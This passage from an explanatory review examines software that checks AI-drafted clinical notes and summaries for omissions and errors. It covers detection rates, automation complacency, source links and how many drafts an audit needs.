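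The checker worked better when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. Suppose 15 of every 100 notes have an important omission, about the rate found in the three commercial scribes. The checker would flag five or six of them, along with about five complete notes, and miss the other nine or ten. It also did poorly when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation software, but the results are not favorable to that kind of product.

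Hospital summaries are harder to check because the chart is long. OmitEHR, the system built by Lin and colleagues, learns from past summaries which kinds of sentences clinicians tend to include. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences in the notes that seem most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks whether the draft covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents.

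Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 drafts. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 flags as meaningful omissions, an average of 5.6 per draft. That is 0.77 false alarms per true error, which happens to be the same as DeepSeek-R1's rate. Both clinicians confirmed only 28.4% of the flags, and by that standard there were 2.5 false alarms per true error. The results are still good evidence that software can point out omissions a hurried reviewer might miss, but the study did not test whether treating physicians would add the missing information to the summary.

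OmitEHR probably also misses information that clinicians tend to overlook. If doctors at a hospital often forget to mention pending test results, the software will learn that such results don't belong in a summary.

### Why a checker can't replace the reviewer

A checker that reads only text can't find a lesion that the report omits. Wang and colleagues excluded such errors from their study for this reason, so their 99% result doesn't cover them. Developers are starting to give checkers evidence from the image as well, as in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026). Such a checker also has to interpret the image, and it can miss the same faint nodule as the model that wrote the draft.

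Two checks are much more useful if they miss different errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 20 errors, and the software and the clinician would each catch half. If their misses are unrelated, 5 errors remain. If they miss the same errors, 10 remain, the same number as with the clinician alone. The Berlin study suggests that using a bigger model does not easily solve this problem. Replacing the small checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce serious errors for the two agents tested, perhaps because the misleading documents convinced both checkers. Different models can also make the same mistake, as when the three systems gave the Mayo Clinic patient the same wrong advice about PSA tests.

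The clinician may also read less carefully because the software has already checked the draft. In the same example, suppose the software catches a third of the 20 errors, as in Berlin, leaving about 13. A clinician who still catches half of those leaves between six and seven. If the clinician relaxes and catches only a quarter, 10 remain, the same as with no software. None of these studies measured whether clinicians relax, but the British mammogram readers missed far more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

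Checking software can reasonably take over some proofreading, such as looking for wrong units or an impression that contradicts the findings. Clinicians can best use the time this saves to check what the software can't, such as the image or what happened to the patient.

### Source links, highlighting and audits

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a test in which 46 clinicians and medical students tried source links, similar to those in New York University's tool, on two invented charts. Clicking a sentence opened the original note at the matching line. Users gave the design an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and several said it made the summary easier to trust. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that makes such software, did not measure whether users caught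 more errors. If the links increased trust without improving error detection, they would make review less safe.

The software found each source by looking for the most similar sentence in the note, and classed a close match as "verified." A draft with "doxycycline 200 mg twice a day" closely resembles a note with 100 mg, so the software could easily verify the wrong dose. Users also chose which sentences to click and tended to pick important or surprising ones, so a wrong statement that looked ordinary would often go unchecked.

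Source links don't show what a summary leaves out, even if every sentence has a correct one. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation doctor who received a well-written AI discharge summary listing the patient's new medicines. The summary did not explain the unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug, or state whether the patient had had a seizure.

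In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about a patient's chart with and without a summary designed to be checkable. The summaries did not save a significant amount of time, although 87.5% of the physicians thought the summaries would make them faster. Some ignored a summary after noticing a minor inaccuracy.

Highlighting uncertain passages is still mostly a proposal. Eminovic and colleagues suggest, but did not test, flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm that a task is finished before the software closes it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries separate documented facts from the model's interpretation, but does not test this either. Highlighting could backfire if clinicians assume that unhighlighted text is safe.

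Audits that compare drafts with signed documents have a better record of measuring review, since one found the uncorrected abbreviations in the children's emergency trial. Some hospitals already store the records an audit needs. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 real reports along with records of how they had been modified.

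The rarer an error is, the more drafts a hospital needs to audit. To estimate a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, it needs drafts containing roughly 96 errors. At the San Francisco rate of 2.91 errors per discharge summary, 33 drafts would be enough. Fabrications in Seoul's emergency notes occurred in one in 50 drafts, so the hospital would need 4,800. Both numbers should be somewhat higher in practice, because errors cluster in bad drafts and some clinicians check better than others.

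A hospital could use a checker to compare drafts with their sources more quickly. But if it relied on the checker alone, the audit would leave out every error the software can't detect and make the clinicians' review look better than it was. It is also unknown whether clinicians check more carefully after seeing their own detection rates.
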